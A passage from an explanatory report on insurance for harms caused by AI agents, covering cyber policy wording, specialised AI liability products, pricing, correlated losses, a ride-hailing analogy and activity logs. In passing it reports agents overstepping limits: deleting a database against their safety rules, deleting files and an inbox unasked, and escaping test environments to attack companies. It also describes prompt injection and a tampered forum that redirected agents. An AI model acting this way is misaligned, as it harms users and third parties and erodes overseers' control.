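| Beazley's guide | Probably pays, as a system failure | Disputed |
| Beazley's 2025 revision | Probably pays | Probably pays |
| Chubb's 2019 sample | Doesn't pay without a malicious or fraudulent act | Disputed |
| CFC's 2025 policy | Probably pays, as a system failure | Pays only for a "cyber event" |
| PLF's 2026 endorsement | Disputed | Disputed |

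Most of the disputed entries depend on whether the firm suffered a security breach. The firm would argue that the agent used the firm's computers in an unauthorised manner and that proper security, such as a more limited token, would have stopped it. The PocketOS agent also broke the safety rules it had been given, which supports the firm's argument. An insurer would reply that the agent used a token the firm had issued. A firm with system failure cover for both kinds of cost can mostly avoid this dispute.

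In *Active Insurance is Built to Dominate the AI Risk Landscape* (2026), Coalition cites an agent accidentally deleting a database as an example of AI causing a loss by itself, and promises that its coverage can absorb such failures. But the article is marketing, and its table of covered claims doesn't include a deleted database.

### It works as designed and makes a costly purchase

Suppose the wholesaler tells its agent to keep popular products in stock. The agent predicts strong demand for copper saucepans and orders $90,000 worth, but almost nobody buys them. None of the usual cyber triggers applies, because no data has leaked, the computers still work, and the supplier delivered what the agent ordered. PLF's form also excludes "any loss, transfer or theft of monies" unless its fraud cover applies.

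A crime policy wouldn't help either, because nobody was dishonest. Morgan Lewis' *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* (2026) suggests that an expensive decision within an agent's authority may look more like an operational or professional liability loss. An E&O insurer might pay if the wholesaler had bought the pans for a client, who then claimed compensation. Otherwise the wholesaler bears the loss, as it would if a human buyer had misjudged demand.

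### Does AI only amplify existing cyber risk?

Reuters asked insurers about these problems in August 2026 and found that they were mostly clarifying how their policy wording applies to AI rather than adding exclusions (*As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*, Claims Journal, 2026).

QBE's head of cyber, Serene Davis, called AI a "risk amplifier" and said that cyber policies would still cover losses if an AI-related event led to a conventional cyber incident. Beazley said that companies want AI risks included in broad cyber policies and that it was developing new coverage. Ryan Kratz of MSIG USA said insurers would have to keep reviewing their policy wording as AI becomes able to carry out attacks on its own. Greg Eskins of the broker Marsh said underwriters recognise that their policies need to respond to such events.

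Chubb's *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI* similarly describes AI as "a multiplier of existing insured perils". This is convincing for stolen logins and leaked records, since the victims and the costs are the same as before. Cyber insurers already pay for some losses that involve no attacker. Morgan Lewis notes that Munich Re, a large reinsurer, sees claims from human error and flawed software becoming more important.

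But Davis's statement applies only if a conventional cyber incident follows. Karthik Ramakrishnan, who runs the AI insurance company Armilla, told Reuters that the harder cases have no conventional attacker and possibly no unauthorised use of a login. In the report's example, a company gives an agent network access to fix security weaknesses, and the agent exploits one, moves through the company's systems and exposes sensitive data. Exposing the data would probably count as a data breach. If the agent only slowed the company's computers for a week, a policy that required an attack might pay nothing.

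The amplifier argument also doesn't show that insurers can price the risk. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) reports Erin Kenneally's claim that standard cyber controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents. If that figure is roughly right, the good passwords and prompt software updates that earn a firm a discount are little help in predicting how often its agent will cause a loss. Kenneally has an interest in the answer, because her company aims to supply underwriters with evidence for pricing AI risk.

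OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their agents escaped test environments and attacked companies without direct human instruction, though Reuters knew of no reported damage. A company hit by such an agent could probably show unauthorised use of its systems under Beazley's wording. Under Chubb's 2019 sample form, its claim for lost income would depend on whether software can act maliciously when no human intended an attack. The form doesn't settle this, but a court might well decide that breaking in is enough.

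### Exclusions under discussion

Reuters describes two kinds of targeted exclusion that parts of the industry are discussing. One would apply when an agent works as designed but makes a costly decision. It would make little difference to the wholesaler with too many saucepans, who has no cover anyway. But a broadly worded version could also exclude a leak by an agent that followed its instructions exactly.

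The other exclusion would apply when one AI model or platform causes losses at many organisations. Infosecurity Magazine reports that some insurers already have exclusions like this. It quotes an Aon executive who thinks the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss, but not 10,000 claims caused by one AI provider's error.

This exclusion could remove cover that many firms now have. Coalition lists an outage at an AI customer service tool as a covered interruption, and Beazley's guide describes cover for outages at suppliers that have a written contract with the policyholder. But an outage at a large AI provider usually affects many customers at once. A firm could therefore have cover if a fault affects only its own account, but not if the provider's whole service fails.

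Insurers haven't said much about how they would handle an agent that misuses access it was given. A September report by AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM described four loss scenarios, including an outage at a critical AI provider. Hinton (2026) points out in *One AI Failure, Four Policies* that the report didn't specify which policy would pay for each.

### Personal devices and accounts used for work

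The wholesaler set up its own agent, but suppose one of its salespeople instead runs one on her own laptop, through an account she pays for, and uses it for both family email and customer quotes. The wholesaler's policy may not cover the laptop or the account, and it may not cover the salesperson when she isn't working.

Beazley's guide and the PLF form include computers "operated by and either owned by or leased to" the organisation, so her laptop doesn't count. Beazley's 2025 revision adds employees' own devices when they use them on the employer's behalf, even without a formal scheme. Chubb's sample includes computers that an insured owns or operates, but an employee is an insured only for incidents within her duties, so her laptop probably counts while the agent drafts a quote but probably not while it sorts holiday photos. If a thief gets in through a family email at midnight and takes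 customer records, the insurer and the policyholder could each have a reasonable argument.

The agent may also run on its maker's computers. Under Beazley's guide and the PLF form, an outside company's computers count only if that company has a written contract with the policyholder. The salesperson, not the wholesaler, agreed to the terms of her account. Chubb's sample is again broader, because it accepts a contract with any insured, which could include an employee doing her job.

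These limits matter most for lost income and restoring data. Under Beazley's wording, cover for a leak depends on who was responsible for the information. The wholesaler is still responsible for its customers' records after an employee copies them to her own account, so its insurer may have to pay for a leak from a laptop that the policy doesn't otherwise include. The employee has less protection. Beazley insures her "only while acting within the scope of his or her duties", and home cyber endorsements generally require an attack or a fraud.

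A sole trader and her business are legally the same person, so a policy that includes computers "owned by" the business may also include the laptop her children use for homework. The insurer probably priced the policy without considering what the family's agent might do on that laptop.

### Dana's leaked and deleted files

Suppose Dana's employer has a cyber policy with a $1 million limit and pays the first $10,000 of each claim itself. How the policy applies to Harm D, where her agent deleted other people's files from shared storage, depends on whose storage it was.

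| Harm | Beazley's guide | Chubb's 2019 sample |
|---|---|---|
| C: leaked client files ($250,000) | Probably $240,000 | Up to $240,000 |
| D: clients' files on the employer's storage ($15,000) | Possibly $5,000 | Probably $5,000 |
| D: files on storage unrelated to work ($15,000) | $0 | $0 |

In Harm C, the clients had entrusted confidential files to the employer, and nobody senior had agreed to disclose them. It shouldn't matter that Dana used a personal agent. Chubb might pay less if the clients sue under a confidentiality agreement, because its sample policy excludes liability that exists only under a contract. The exclusion has an exception for disclosures that result from a network security failure, but Dana's agent may have leaked the files without such a failure.

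The employer's E&O policy could also cover the $250,000 claim, so the firm should report it to both insurers, but the clients can collect only once.

Coverage for Harm D is less certain, even if the files were on the employer's storage. Beazley covers the "loss" of clients' information, but it could argue that "loss" means losing control of the information rather than erasing it. Chubb's wording is clearer because it includes a failure to store or protect confidential information properly. Neither insurer would pay the employer's liability for files on storage that had nothing to do with work.

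Dana herself could still be left without a lawyer. Her agent had no work task when it deleted the files, so the cyber insurer could argue that she wasn't acting within her duties. If the owners sue only her, her employer's insurer may refuse to defend her, and her homeowners policy probably won't cover deleted files either.

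## What does specialised AI insurance cover, and who can buy it?

Dana's insurers can refuse to pay for the deleted files because their policies describe tangible property, security breaches and employees' duties, but not an agent that acts on its own. Some insurers now sell affirmative AI cover, which expressly covers specified losses caused by AI. It can fill gaps left by the new AI exclusions, but nearly all of it is for businesses.

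### The main products

Armilla, a Toronto company, began selling AI liability policies in April 2025. It selects and prices the risks, and insurers at Lloyd's of London pay the claims. According to Armilla's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance*, the policy covers claims over a model's errors, defamatory or confidential output, wrong decisions by AI agents, accidental leaks and damage to other people's property, as well as some regulatory investigations. In one of Armilla's examples, a retailer's chatbot quotes a refund policy that doesn't exist, customers sue, and the insurers pay the settlement above the deductible. Jake Moffatt's claim against Air Canada was similar, but the C$812 involved might well have been less than the deductible.

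AIUC, which published the 90% estimate of silent coverage, insures AI vendors and their customers against an agent's failures, with limits of up to $50 million. The agent must first pass an audit against AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents for customer service and sales, announced that it was the first company with a policy backed by AIUC-1 certification.

Munich Re has sold aiSure since 2018. As Leung and colleagues describe it, a company guarantees its customers that a model will perform to a stated standard, and Munich Re backs the guarantee. For example, a vendor might guarantee that its software will catch 95% of fraudulent payments. If it catches only 90% and the vendor owes a customer $200,000 under the guarantee, Munich Re pays that amount up to the agreed limit. Someone who is not a customer cannot claim under the guarantee if the software harms them.

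HSB, part of Munich Re, has a policy for small and mid-sized businesses that is much closer to general liability insurance. It covers bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, and HSB presents it as a response to ISO's AI exclusions. One of HSB's examples is a cleaning robot that misreads its surroundings and hits a customer. That robot, like a thermostat that learns, may fall outside ISO's definition of generative AI, so the business's general liability policy could cover the same accident as the HSB policy.

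Cowbell's policy for small and mid-sized US businesses starts on 1 January 2027, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). It applies to an "AI Incident", which does not have to involve an attack and includes an agent exceeding its authority, acting without a required approval or producing unsafe output. Unlike the other four products, it focuses on the policyholder's own losses, such as lost payments and usage charges from an agent stuck in a loop. It can also cover claims by others for bodily injury or property damage.

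The table gives the terms that the companies and Leung and colleagues have made public.

| Product | Published limit | Buyers | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armilla liability policy | $25 million per company, $5 million per model | Companies that build or use AI | Technical review and certification of each system |
| AIUC | $50 million | AI vendors and their business customers | AIUC-1 audit, then tests every quarter |
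| Munich Re aiSure | Varies by guarantee | Companies that make or use AI models | Regular performance reports |
| HSB | Not stated | Small and mid-sized businesses | Not stated |
| Cowbell | Not stated | Small and mid-sized US businesses | Review of monitoring, the agent's authority and controls |

Cowbell also offers affirmative AI cover in Prime One, a cyber policy aimed at organisations with annual revenues between $250 million and $1 billion. The policy has a limit of $10 million.

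### Marketing and contract wording

Armilla warns that the descriptions on its website don't change the terms of any policy. The descriptions also aren't always consistent. Armilla (2026) announced that its policy now included traditional general liability cover, which normally includes bodily injury. But its current list of covered losses includes property damage and not bodily injury, so a shop worried about burns would need to read the contract.

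In another of Armilla's examples, the policy pays when a procurement agent falls below an agreed accuracy target, which Armilla calls a "Model Metric", and sends clients' orders to the wrong suppliers. Suppose the target is 98% and the agent makes 150 mistakes in 10,000 orders, so its accuracy is 98.5%. If the contract requires the agent to miss its target before any claim counts, the insurers owe nothing, even if one of those mistakes costs a client $90,000. Armilla's general description of cover for agent mistakes doesn't mention this condition.

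The public descriptions also list few exclusions. The Star's *Who covers AI business blunders?* reports that Armilla avoids medical diagnostics and mental health applications, although Armilla's January 2026 announcement named healthcare among its priority sectors. These statements can both be true if Armilla insures AI agents that do other healthcare work, such as hospital billing.

More detailed terms are available for an older product, Armilla's performance warranty. One80's *AI Warranty Term Sheet v3* (2024) promises the buyer of an AI model that it will meet the performance and fairness levels in Armilla's assessment. The warranty pays at most the model's annual cost. If a business pays $40,000 a year for a model whose errors cost it $300,000, it can recover at most $40,000, and only after giving the vendor time to fix the problem. A key exclusion applies if the data the business uses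 with the model is incomplete or inaccurate compared with the data Armilla evaluated. Customers often supply messy data, so this exclusion could remove much of the warranty's value.

Of the 55 threats in Leung and colleagues' study, AIUC's policy publicly covers 44, Armilla's covers 30 and aiSure covers 12. These counts don't rank the policies by how much protection they give, because under the study's rules a broad phrase such as "AI agent failure" can count as cover for dozens of threats, while a precise guarantee counts for only a few.

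Even a broad policy may not cover an agent's ordinary bad decision. The kitchenware wholesaler whose agent bought $90,000 of unwanted saucepans would probably get nothing from Cowbell. Cowbell's cover for lost transactions applies to manipulation, unapproved actions and failed controls, and this agent had authority to buy stock. The Star reports that policies from the broker Founder Shield can, for an extra charge, cover an AI ordering too much inventory. An insurer offering that cover would need a way to tell whether the agent was faulty or customers just did not want the product.

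### Pricing without past claims

Insurers usually set prices using years of claims data, which doesn't exist for AI agents. Armilla's Karthik Ramakrishnan told Thaler (2025) that his company can instead examine a model and estimate how likely it is to fail.

Testing can help an insurer estimate how often an agent will fail. ElevenLabs' agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, based on failures that had happened elsewhere. ElevenLabs doesn't give the number of failures, but if there were none, an insurer could be about 95% confident that the agent would fail in fewer than one in 1,900 similar situations. At that limit, an agent handling 100,000 such conversations a year could still fail about 51 times.

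To set a premium, the insurer must also know how many of those failures lead to claims and how much the claims cost. If one failure in 100 led to a $20,000 claim, the expected cost would be about $10,000 a year. If one in ten did, it would be about $100,000. Tests of the agent can't show which rate is right, because the rate depends on how customers react, what lawyers do and how courts decide. Ramakrishnan's method therefore replaces only part of the missing claims history.

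The tests are also designed to provoke failures, so an agent may do better with ordinary customers than the results suggest. But it can still fail in ways nobody thought to test.

AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter between annual audits because a test result can become outdated when the vendor changes the model. Harbor, a San Francisco startup, plans to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad actions before they happen and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Continuous monitoring would also give an insurer a record of near misses, which are much more common than claims.

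Insurers look at how a business uses its agent as well as the software itself. Bacudo (2026) reports in *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* that Cowbell's underwriting considers whether the business can see what its AI tools do, how much authority the tools have, and what controls govern them. In one of Cowbell's examples, a bookkeeping agent uses outdated tax rates and files clients' returns without human review. Requiring a person to approve each return could prevent that loss, whichever model the agent uses.

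An agent's access can matter more than its average accuracy. Leung and colleagues discuss what the software developer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three is vulnerable to data theft by prompt injection. Removing one of them is the reliable protection, but a personal agent that handles email and shopping needs all three. Leung and colleagues found no insurance product that appeared to price this combination directly.

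Low limits protect insurers if their estimates are wrong. Armilla's limit of $5 million per model is ample for Dana's lamp business but small for a bank. Insurers also share the risk. If three of them split a $5 million loss equally, each would pay about $1.7 million. Chaucer, Axis Capital and Convex back Armilla's liability policy. Armilla's *AI Insurance Tailored to Your Needs* names Chaucer and two reinsurers, Greenlight Re and Swiss Re, as backers of the company's warranty.

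### A certificate from the company selling the insurance

AIUC's method depends on the quality of its certificate. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Zeltser sees a conflict of interest because AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance that the certificate makes possible. The vendor also chooses which agent to certify and which approved auditor collects the evidence. Zeltser compares this arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated their debt.

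AIUC's founders answer that a lax certificate would cost them money, because they also insure the agents they certify. This gives AIUC an incentive to be careful, which a rating agency lacks. But other insurers supply at least part of the money for claims. According to *Why You Should Join The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company*, from the promotional newsletter whyyoushouldjoin, AIUC sells its certificate together with a "carrier-backed policy". AIUC's incentive weakens as those insurers bear more of each loss.

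A business relying on a vendor's certificate also has to check that it applies to the agent the business uses. Zeltser recommends asking which tools, model versions and data the audit included. For example, a company might certify an agent that answers questions about flats and then let the same agent take deposits, which the audit did not cover.

### When one model fails everywhere

Testing each customer's agent doesn't remove the risk that many customers who use the same model could have losses at once. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, and each customer has a 1% chance of a $100,000 loss in a given year. The table compares 1,000 independent risks with 1,000 that all depend on one cause.

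| | Independent losses | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost of claims | $1 million a year | $1 million a year |
| Most years | Around 10 claims | No claims |
| Very bad year | More than $2 million in fewer than one year in 500 | $100 million in one year in 100 |

When losses are independent, $2 million is nearly always enough to pay every claim, but when they share a cause, the insurer needs $100 million available. If investors want an 8% annual return for leaving their money at risk, holding $100 million costs $8 million a year. This adds $8,000 to each policy's expected claims cost of $1,000, compared with $160 if the insurer held $2 million. Leung and colleagues conclude that businesses would not pay a price that reflected the full shared loss.

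The real risk lies between the two columns. Businesses give the same model different instructions and permissions, so a faulty update might harm only some of them. But if it harmed even 5% of these customers, the insurer would face 50 claims at once and owe $5 million.

Hurricanes also cause many losses at once, but as Leung and colleagues point out, insurers can measure a storm's strength, and it has an obvious date and place. A model might start giving dangerous answers to one type of question without anyone noticing for weeks.

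Armilla's limit for each model doesn't remove this risk, because it applies separately to each policyholder. If 50 companies each had $5 million of cover for systems built on the same underlying model, the insurers could owe $250 million. Sharing the policies among three insurers would spread that loss, but all three would still have to pay at once.

Leung and colleagues found no public product that protects insurers against this combined loss. They consider private solutions. Businesses could keep a second model ready, or a group of similar businesses could form its own insurer and buy protection against very large losses. Insurers could also sell catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified event happens. Choosing that event is difficult because a ten-hour outage at an AI company is easy to measure but might cause few claims, while a subtle error in its model might cause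 thousands. A public backstop would be the last resort.

### Individuals, sole traders and employees

None of the five main products appears to accept a private person who wants cover for household errands. Their public descriptions all refer to companies or businesses. The 26 products in Leung and colleagues' study don't include a personal policy either, but the study was about commercial insurance, so this is weak evidence on its own.

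Beinsure's *Tokio Marine HCC launches first humanoid robot home insurance* (2026) describes a British household policy for physical robots, sold through the broker Adrian Flux's home insurance. It covers damage to the robot, damage the robot does to the home, and the owner's liability if it injures someone or damages their property. Domestic humanoid robots should reach British homes from 2027, so the policy went on sale before most potential customers owned one. This shows that an insurer will cover a new kind of autonomous machine at home without a claims history. But nothing in the description suggests that the policy would cover harm done by a software agent, such as defaming a neighbour.

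Dana has a better chance of buying specialised AI insurance as a lamp seller. HSB's research included "micro" businesses, and Cowbell targets small ones, so either might accept a sole trader. HSB's policy could cover a future customer's burns even if Dana's general liability policy had the CG 40 47 exclusion.

Her application could be difficult, however, because Cowbell assesses what authority an AI tool has, and Dana would have to disclose that hers extends to her family email and her employer's client files. The insurer might refuse, charge more, or limit cover to lamp sales. If it limited cover to lamp sales, it would still have to decide whether a deletion that nobody requested was part of the lamp business, even though Cowbell's wording about an agent exceeding its authority describes that deletion well.

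An employee with a personal agent depends mainly on their employer's policy. Armilla's underwriters can't review an agent that the employer doesn't know about, and none of the products in Leung and colleagues' study publicly covers unapproved AI use. The employer could approve the agent and list it on its policy, but that wouldn't help the employee with harm the agent caused at home.

Testing every household's agent individually would be too expensive for insurers. If a review cost $5,000 and a family was willing to pay $50 a year, the review alone would use up 100 years of premiums. But thousands of families use the same few products. An insurer could test Meta's Muse once and spread the $5,000 over 100,000 policies, at five cents each. It would then need to ask each family only about permissions, such as whether the agent can spend money without approval. However, all 100,000 policies would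 depend on the same product, as in the right-hand column of the table above.

Ride-hailing drivers could buy cover more easily because they could add an endorsement to their existing auto policy, from an insurer that already knew the driver and the car. The closest AI equivalents are endorsements to business cyber policies. Armilla's *Your AI product passed technical due diligence* also describes Vanguard AI, a product that coordinates separate policies. It pairs Chaucer's cyber and technology E&O cover with Armilla's AI liability cover and sets rules in advance for dividing a loss between them. This could spare a company an argument between its insurers, but Dana's homeowners and business insurers have no such agreement.

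### Sales and claims so far

There are no public figures for how many AI policies these companies have sold or how much they have paid in claims. Armilla reported more than 500 AI evaluations by January 2026, but that isn't a count of policies sold. Cowbell's new policy isn't yet in force.

The available evidence is mostly about interest in buying AI cover. Armilla cites an October 2025 survey by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry body, in which 90% of 600 corporate insurance buyers indicated they needed generative AI cover. The survey result doesn't show what they would pay. The Star quotes a Deloitte projection that global AI insurance premiums could reach $4.8 billion by 2032.

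Leung and colleagues note that Armilla and AIUC had each been selling AI liability cover for less than two years as of mid-2026. Liability claims can take longer than that to settle, so even good early results wouldn't prove that premiums were high enough. Munich Re has sold aiSure for about eight years, but it doesn't publish separate loss figures for it.

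## How far does the ride-hailing precedent fit AI agents?

No insurer appears to sell Dana a policy that covers her agent both at home, where it deals with her family and her lamps, and in her job. Ride-hailing drivers had much the same problem in 2013. Legislators reduced it by requiring primary insurance whenever a driver had the app on. An obvious idea is to do the same for AI agents.

Most writers on AI insurance use precedents other than ride-hailing. Zhu treats cyber insurance as the closest mature comparison, and so do Lior and Madhok, whom The Star quotes. Weil and colleagues spend longer on self-driving cars. No regulator or insurer appears to have proposed the periods and triggers set out below, so they are untested.

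### What made the ride-hailing fix work

| Condition | Ride-hailing | Mixed-use agents |
|---|---|---|
| One company can buy cover for everyone | Yes | Often |
| A recorded moment separates work from private life | Yes, when the driver logs on | No |
| The law already requires insurance | Yes, for private cars | No |
| Insurers have long loss records | Yes for ordinary driving, but not for Period 1 | No |
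| Accidents rarely share a cause | Yes | No, because many agents use the same model |

An agent provider, the company the user signs up with, could buy cover for all its customers. AIUC already insures both vendors and their customers. But Uber took a share of each fare, so a driver who worked more brought in more money for insurance. If Dana pays $20 a month for her agent, the provider gets $20 whether the agent sells one lamp or 500.

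Some agents have no provider comparable to a ride-hailing company. Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* describes OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine. Its creator announced in early 2026 that he was joining OpenAI and handed the project to a foundation. Because the foundation gives the software away, it has no equivalent of fares from which to pay premiums.

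It is harder to find a substitute for the ride-hailing app's record of when work starts. Drivers have to log on to get passengers, and this records when they are working. Dana doesn't have to tell her agent when she switches from design work to selling lamps, so using it does not automatically record the change.

Compulsory insurance also helped make the ride-hailing solution work. The NAIC noted in 2015 that every state made it illegal to drive without proof of financial responsibility, which usually means insurance. So a driver who logged off went back to a policy that the law required, but a renter who uses an AI agent may have no liability policy. Because both auto policies covered crash injuries, much of the argument was about which one should pay. Even if Dana's insurers agreed to split the claim for her deleted files, they could still pay nothing, because neither a homeowners nor a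 general liability policy normally covers lost data.

Legislators regulated Period 1 with hardly any data on it, so missing loss records don't rule out a similar law for agents. But auto insurers could start from ordinary drivers' premiums and add something for the extra risk, whereas insurers of agents have no ordinary premium to adjust. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, reports on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which businesses that merely use AI barely appear.

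Even good records would soon be out of date. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of tasks agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months. At that pace, claims from three years ago would involve agents whose longest tasks were about 1/500 as long as today's.

Records of what agents do might partly replace claims history. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, 2026) tested this on 1,000 records of software engineering work. Controls based on the records cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. Unlike most software, however, a message to a contractor doesn't come with tests that show whether it works.

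### Periods 1 to 3 for an agent

A direct translation of the ride-hailing periods might look like this:

| Period | Driver | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | App on, no match | Can use a commercial account or has a standing instruction to earn money, but has no commercial task |
| 2 | Match accepted | Has started a commercial task but hasn't yet sent, bought or changed anything |
| 3 | Passenger in the car | Is carrying out the task, until it is finished |

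Period 1 would begin when Dana connected her lamp shop and end when she disconnected it, perhaps years later. During that time the agent could be in several periods at once, whereas a car carries one driver on one trip. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes runs of thousands of steps, sometimes with sub-agents or branches working at the same time. Dana's agent might be answering a lamp customer, preparing a file for her employer and complaining to a contractor in the same minute.

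Copying the ride-hailing exclusion would therefore make some households worse off. If homeowners insurers could exclude everything an agent did in Period 1, Dana would lose the $40,000 that her defamation endorsement would pay for the false accusation in Harm B, even though that dispute had nothing to do with her lamp sales. Her gap in coverage would last as long as the shop stayed connected, whereas a driver who forgets to log off has one only for an evening.

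The timing of injuries is also a problem. A crash injures people immediately, but a customer might follow the agent's wiring advice six months after receiving it. The period would have to depend on when the agent acted, even if the injury came much later.

Classifying each task would be better than classifying each minute. A law or policy would then need to specify which fact makes a task personal or commercial.

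### Four triggers and Dana's four harms

To apply the triggers, suppose Dana's agent replied to the lamp customer from her ordinary email account because she had told it to answer questions about lamps. It posted the accusation from her personal social media account after she asked it to complain about a botched home repair. It took the client files from her employer's system while preparing a presentation, then sent them from her own email. The shared storage held family photos, lamp listings and friends' files, and nobody had asked the agent to tidy it.

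| Trigger | A: customer's burns | B: false accusation | C: leaked client files | D: deleted files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which account did the agent use? | Personal | Personal | Both | Unclear |
| Who gave the instruction? | Commercial | Personal | Commercial | No answer |
| Who stood to gain? | Commercial | Personal | Commercial | Unclear |
| Was the user paid? | Commercial | Personal | Commercial | Personal by default |

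The account in use is the easiest fact to check, and a provider could record it automatically. But relying on it would misclassify Harm A, a business mistake, as a household one because Dana has only one email address. Users could also choose whichever account had better insurance, like drivers switching on the app during private trips. Some agents may create their own accounts, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers record this.

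Asking who gave the instruction works fairly well for an employee and her employer, but badly for a sole trader like Dana, who gives the instructions for both her household and her shop. An insurer would have to ask what she wanted, which isn't clear from an instruction such as "keep on top of my messages". Prompt injection can also redirect an agent without any request from Dana.

A trigger based on who stood to gain is closest to the Liu family's complaint that Uber profited from every waiting driver. It also gives a sensible result when a shopper asks about wiring a lamp she inherited and never buys anything, because the shop was hoping for a sale. But some tasks benefit both Dana's business and her household. Suppose the agent books one courier to collect a lamp and a birthday present, and he falls because it wrongly told him the path was clear of ice.

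A test based on payment would resemble the old livery exclusions and the income threshold in ISO's homeowners form, and bank records can often prove payment. But a simple payment test would classify every garage sale as commercial, along with Matt Robb's sale of a keyboard through Muse, and the advice about the inherited lamp as personal.

None of these tests clearly classifies Harm D as personal or commercial. The payment test would send the claim to a homeowners insurer only because nobody paid, which is a poor reason. A law could add a default rule, such as making the provider's insurer pay for anything an agent does without a task. *Acting with AI* (2026) similarly suggests that harm from an agent drifting from its task may need an AI-specific endorsement. A default rule would settle who pays, even though no investigation would show whether the deletion was personal or commercial.

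### What an activity log would have to show

Whichever trigger applied, insurers would need evidence of what happened. An OpenClaw agent deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta's AI laboratory, and Li writes that it was hard to reconstruct exactly what the agent had done and why. Trout and colleagues warn that without records, a claims adjuster has little more than the policyholder's account.

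For Harm A, a useful activity log would include:

- the customer's question and the time it arrived
- Dana's instruction about lamp questions and the permissions then in force
- every page the agent read before replying
- the account it replied from, and whether anyone approved the reply
- the model version

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep most of this by default. None of it shows whether Dana was acting as a seller or as a private person. A provider could ask her to mark each permission as household, shop or job when she grants it. This would take little effort, but she might pick the label that suited her insurance, or use a household permission for the shop a year later.

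The agent's written reasoning could help classify Harm D. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* points out that an agent's intent often appears there before it acts. If the agent had written that it was making room for lamp photos, the deletion would look commercial. But Ezell and colleagues caution that written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced the action, so an insurer shouldn't deny a $15,000 claim because of that reasoning alone.

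### Who holds the logs, and for how long?

Uber held nearly everything an insurer needed to identify the period, but an agent's records are more scattered. The model developer may have the inputs and outputs, the provider may have the permissions, and a shop or bank has its own record of the purchase. If the agent runs on Dana's laptop, the fullest log may be there.

Some of these records don't last long. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules, according to Ezell and colleagues. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers arrange for no storage. If the lamp customer waited six weeks to follow the wiring advice, the developer's copy could be gone before anyone knew there would be a claim. California's ride-hailing law could focus on log-on times because people usually know about a crash at once.

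Zhu wants insurers to make logs, approval records and version histories part of the insurance agreement. This is reasonable for a company that controls its own systems, but a household could lose its cover because a provider deleted records the household never knew existed.

### Mistakes and tampering

A log can be incomplete even if no one has altered it. Ezell and colleagues note that when an agent works through a browser and the log consists of screenshots, the log may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a website's terms in an earlier session. A web page that misled the agent may also have changed or disappeared before an investigator looks for it.

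Deliberate changes are possible too. In early 2026 researchers found an exposed database key at Moltbook, a forum where AI agents post and humans can only read. According to Li, anyone with the key could alter the posts that agents were reading and acting on. An attacker could have changed a post, waited for agents to obey it and then changed it back. Each agent's log might then accurately show what it had read but look wrong when compared with the forum's page.

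The companies and people a victim sues may also hold the logs. Rosanes expects businesses to blame an agent's developer and developers to blame the customer's set-up. Dana could delete an embarrassing instruction from her laptop, and a provider could be slow to produce evidence of a faulty update. Ride-hailing had the same problem in the Liu case, where Uber was the defendant and also held the log-on records. Sending an independent body a digital fingerprint of each log entry as the agent acts would make later changes easy to detect, though it wouldn't correct an entry that was wrong from the start.

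### What a log reveals about a household

A ride-hailing driver's log-on times show when the driver was working, but an AI agent's log can contain family messages, purchases, medical appointments, the user's location and private details about people who never agreed to use the agent.

Dana's homeowners insurer might ask for the log to see whether the wiring advice was commercial. It could then discover how much she earned from lamps and use that to refuse a different claim. Her employer's insurer, investigating the leaked files, might see messages about her family. Her employer would have as much reason as Dana to object if her homeowners insurer read the files of the employer's clients.

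Ezell and colleagues suggest using redacted logs in incident reports and giving investigators fuller records if a case merits it. For insurance claims, a neutral examiner could read the full log and tell both insurers only which account, instruction and payment were involved. Hiring an examiner might be worth the cost for a $250,000 leak, but it would use up much of a $15,000 claim.

### Drivers with two apps and tasks with two agents

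When a driver has both Uber and Lyft open, it may be unclear which company's insurer is responsible until the driver accepts a ride. But a task that passes between AI agents can involve several companies throughout. For example, Dana's agent might ask a lamp supplier's agent which wire to use, receive a wrong answer, and add a mistake of its own when passing the answer on to the customer. If the customer is burned as a result, each company's insurer could blame the other company's agent.

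In Li's hypothetical example, two agents share information while working on a joint task, and one reveals its user's active client engagements. This can happen without either agent obviously malfunctioning. An insurer would need both agents' logs to tell whether the other agent asked for the information or received it without asking.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests combining logs to study how a malfunction spreads between agents. That depends on every company involved keeping its logs long enough. The paper mentions a no-logging provision under which Google kept logs for 72 hours. Once those are deleted, another company's 30-day record might show only one side of an exchange between the two companies' agents.

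Amrish Singh, whose company Liberate makes AI systems that answer calls for insurers, told Hinton that the industry has no answer for who is responsible if a consumer's agent calls an insurer and the resulting coverage is wrong. For now, Liberate passes callers to a licensed human, who must check the information before selling a policy. Requiring a human check is a sensible precaution for insurance sales, but it would defeat much of the purpose of letting agents arrange a courier.

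### Which company would take Uber's place?

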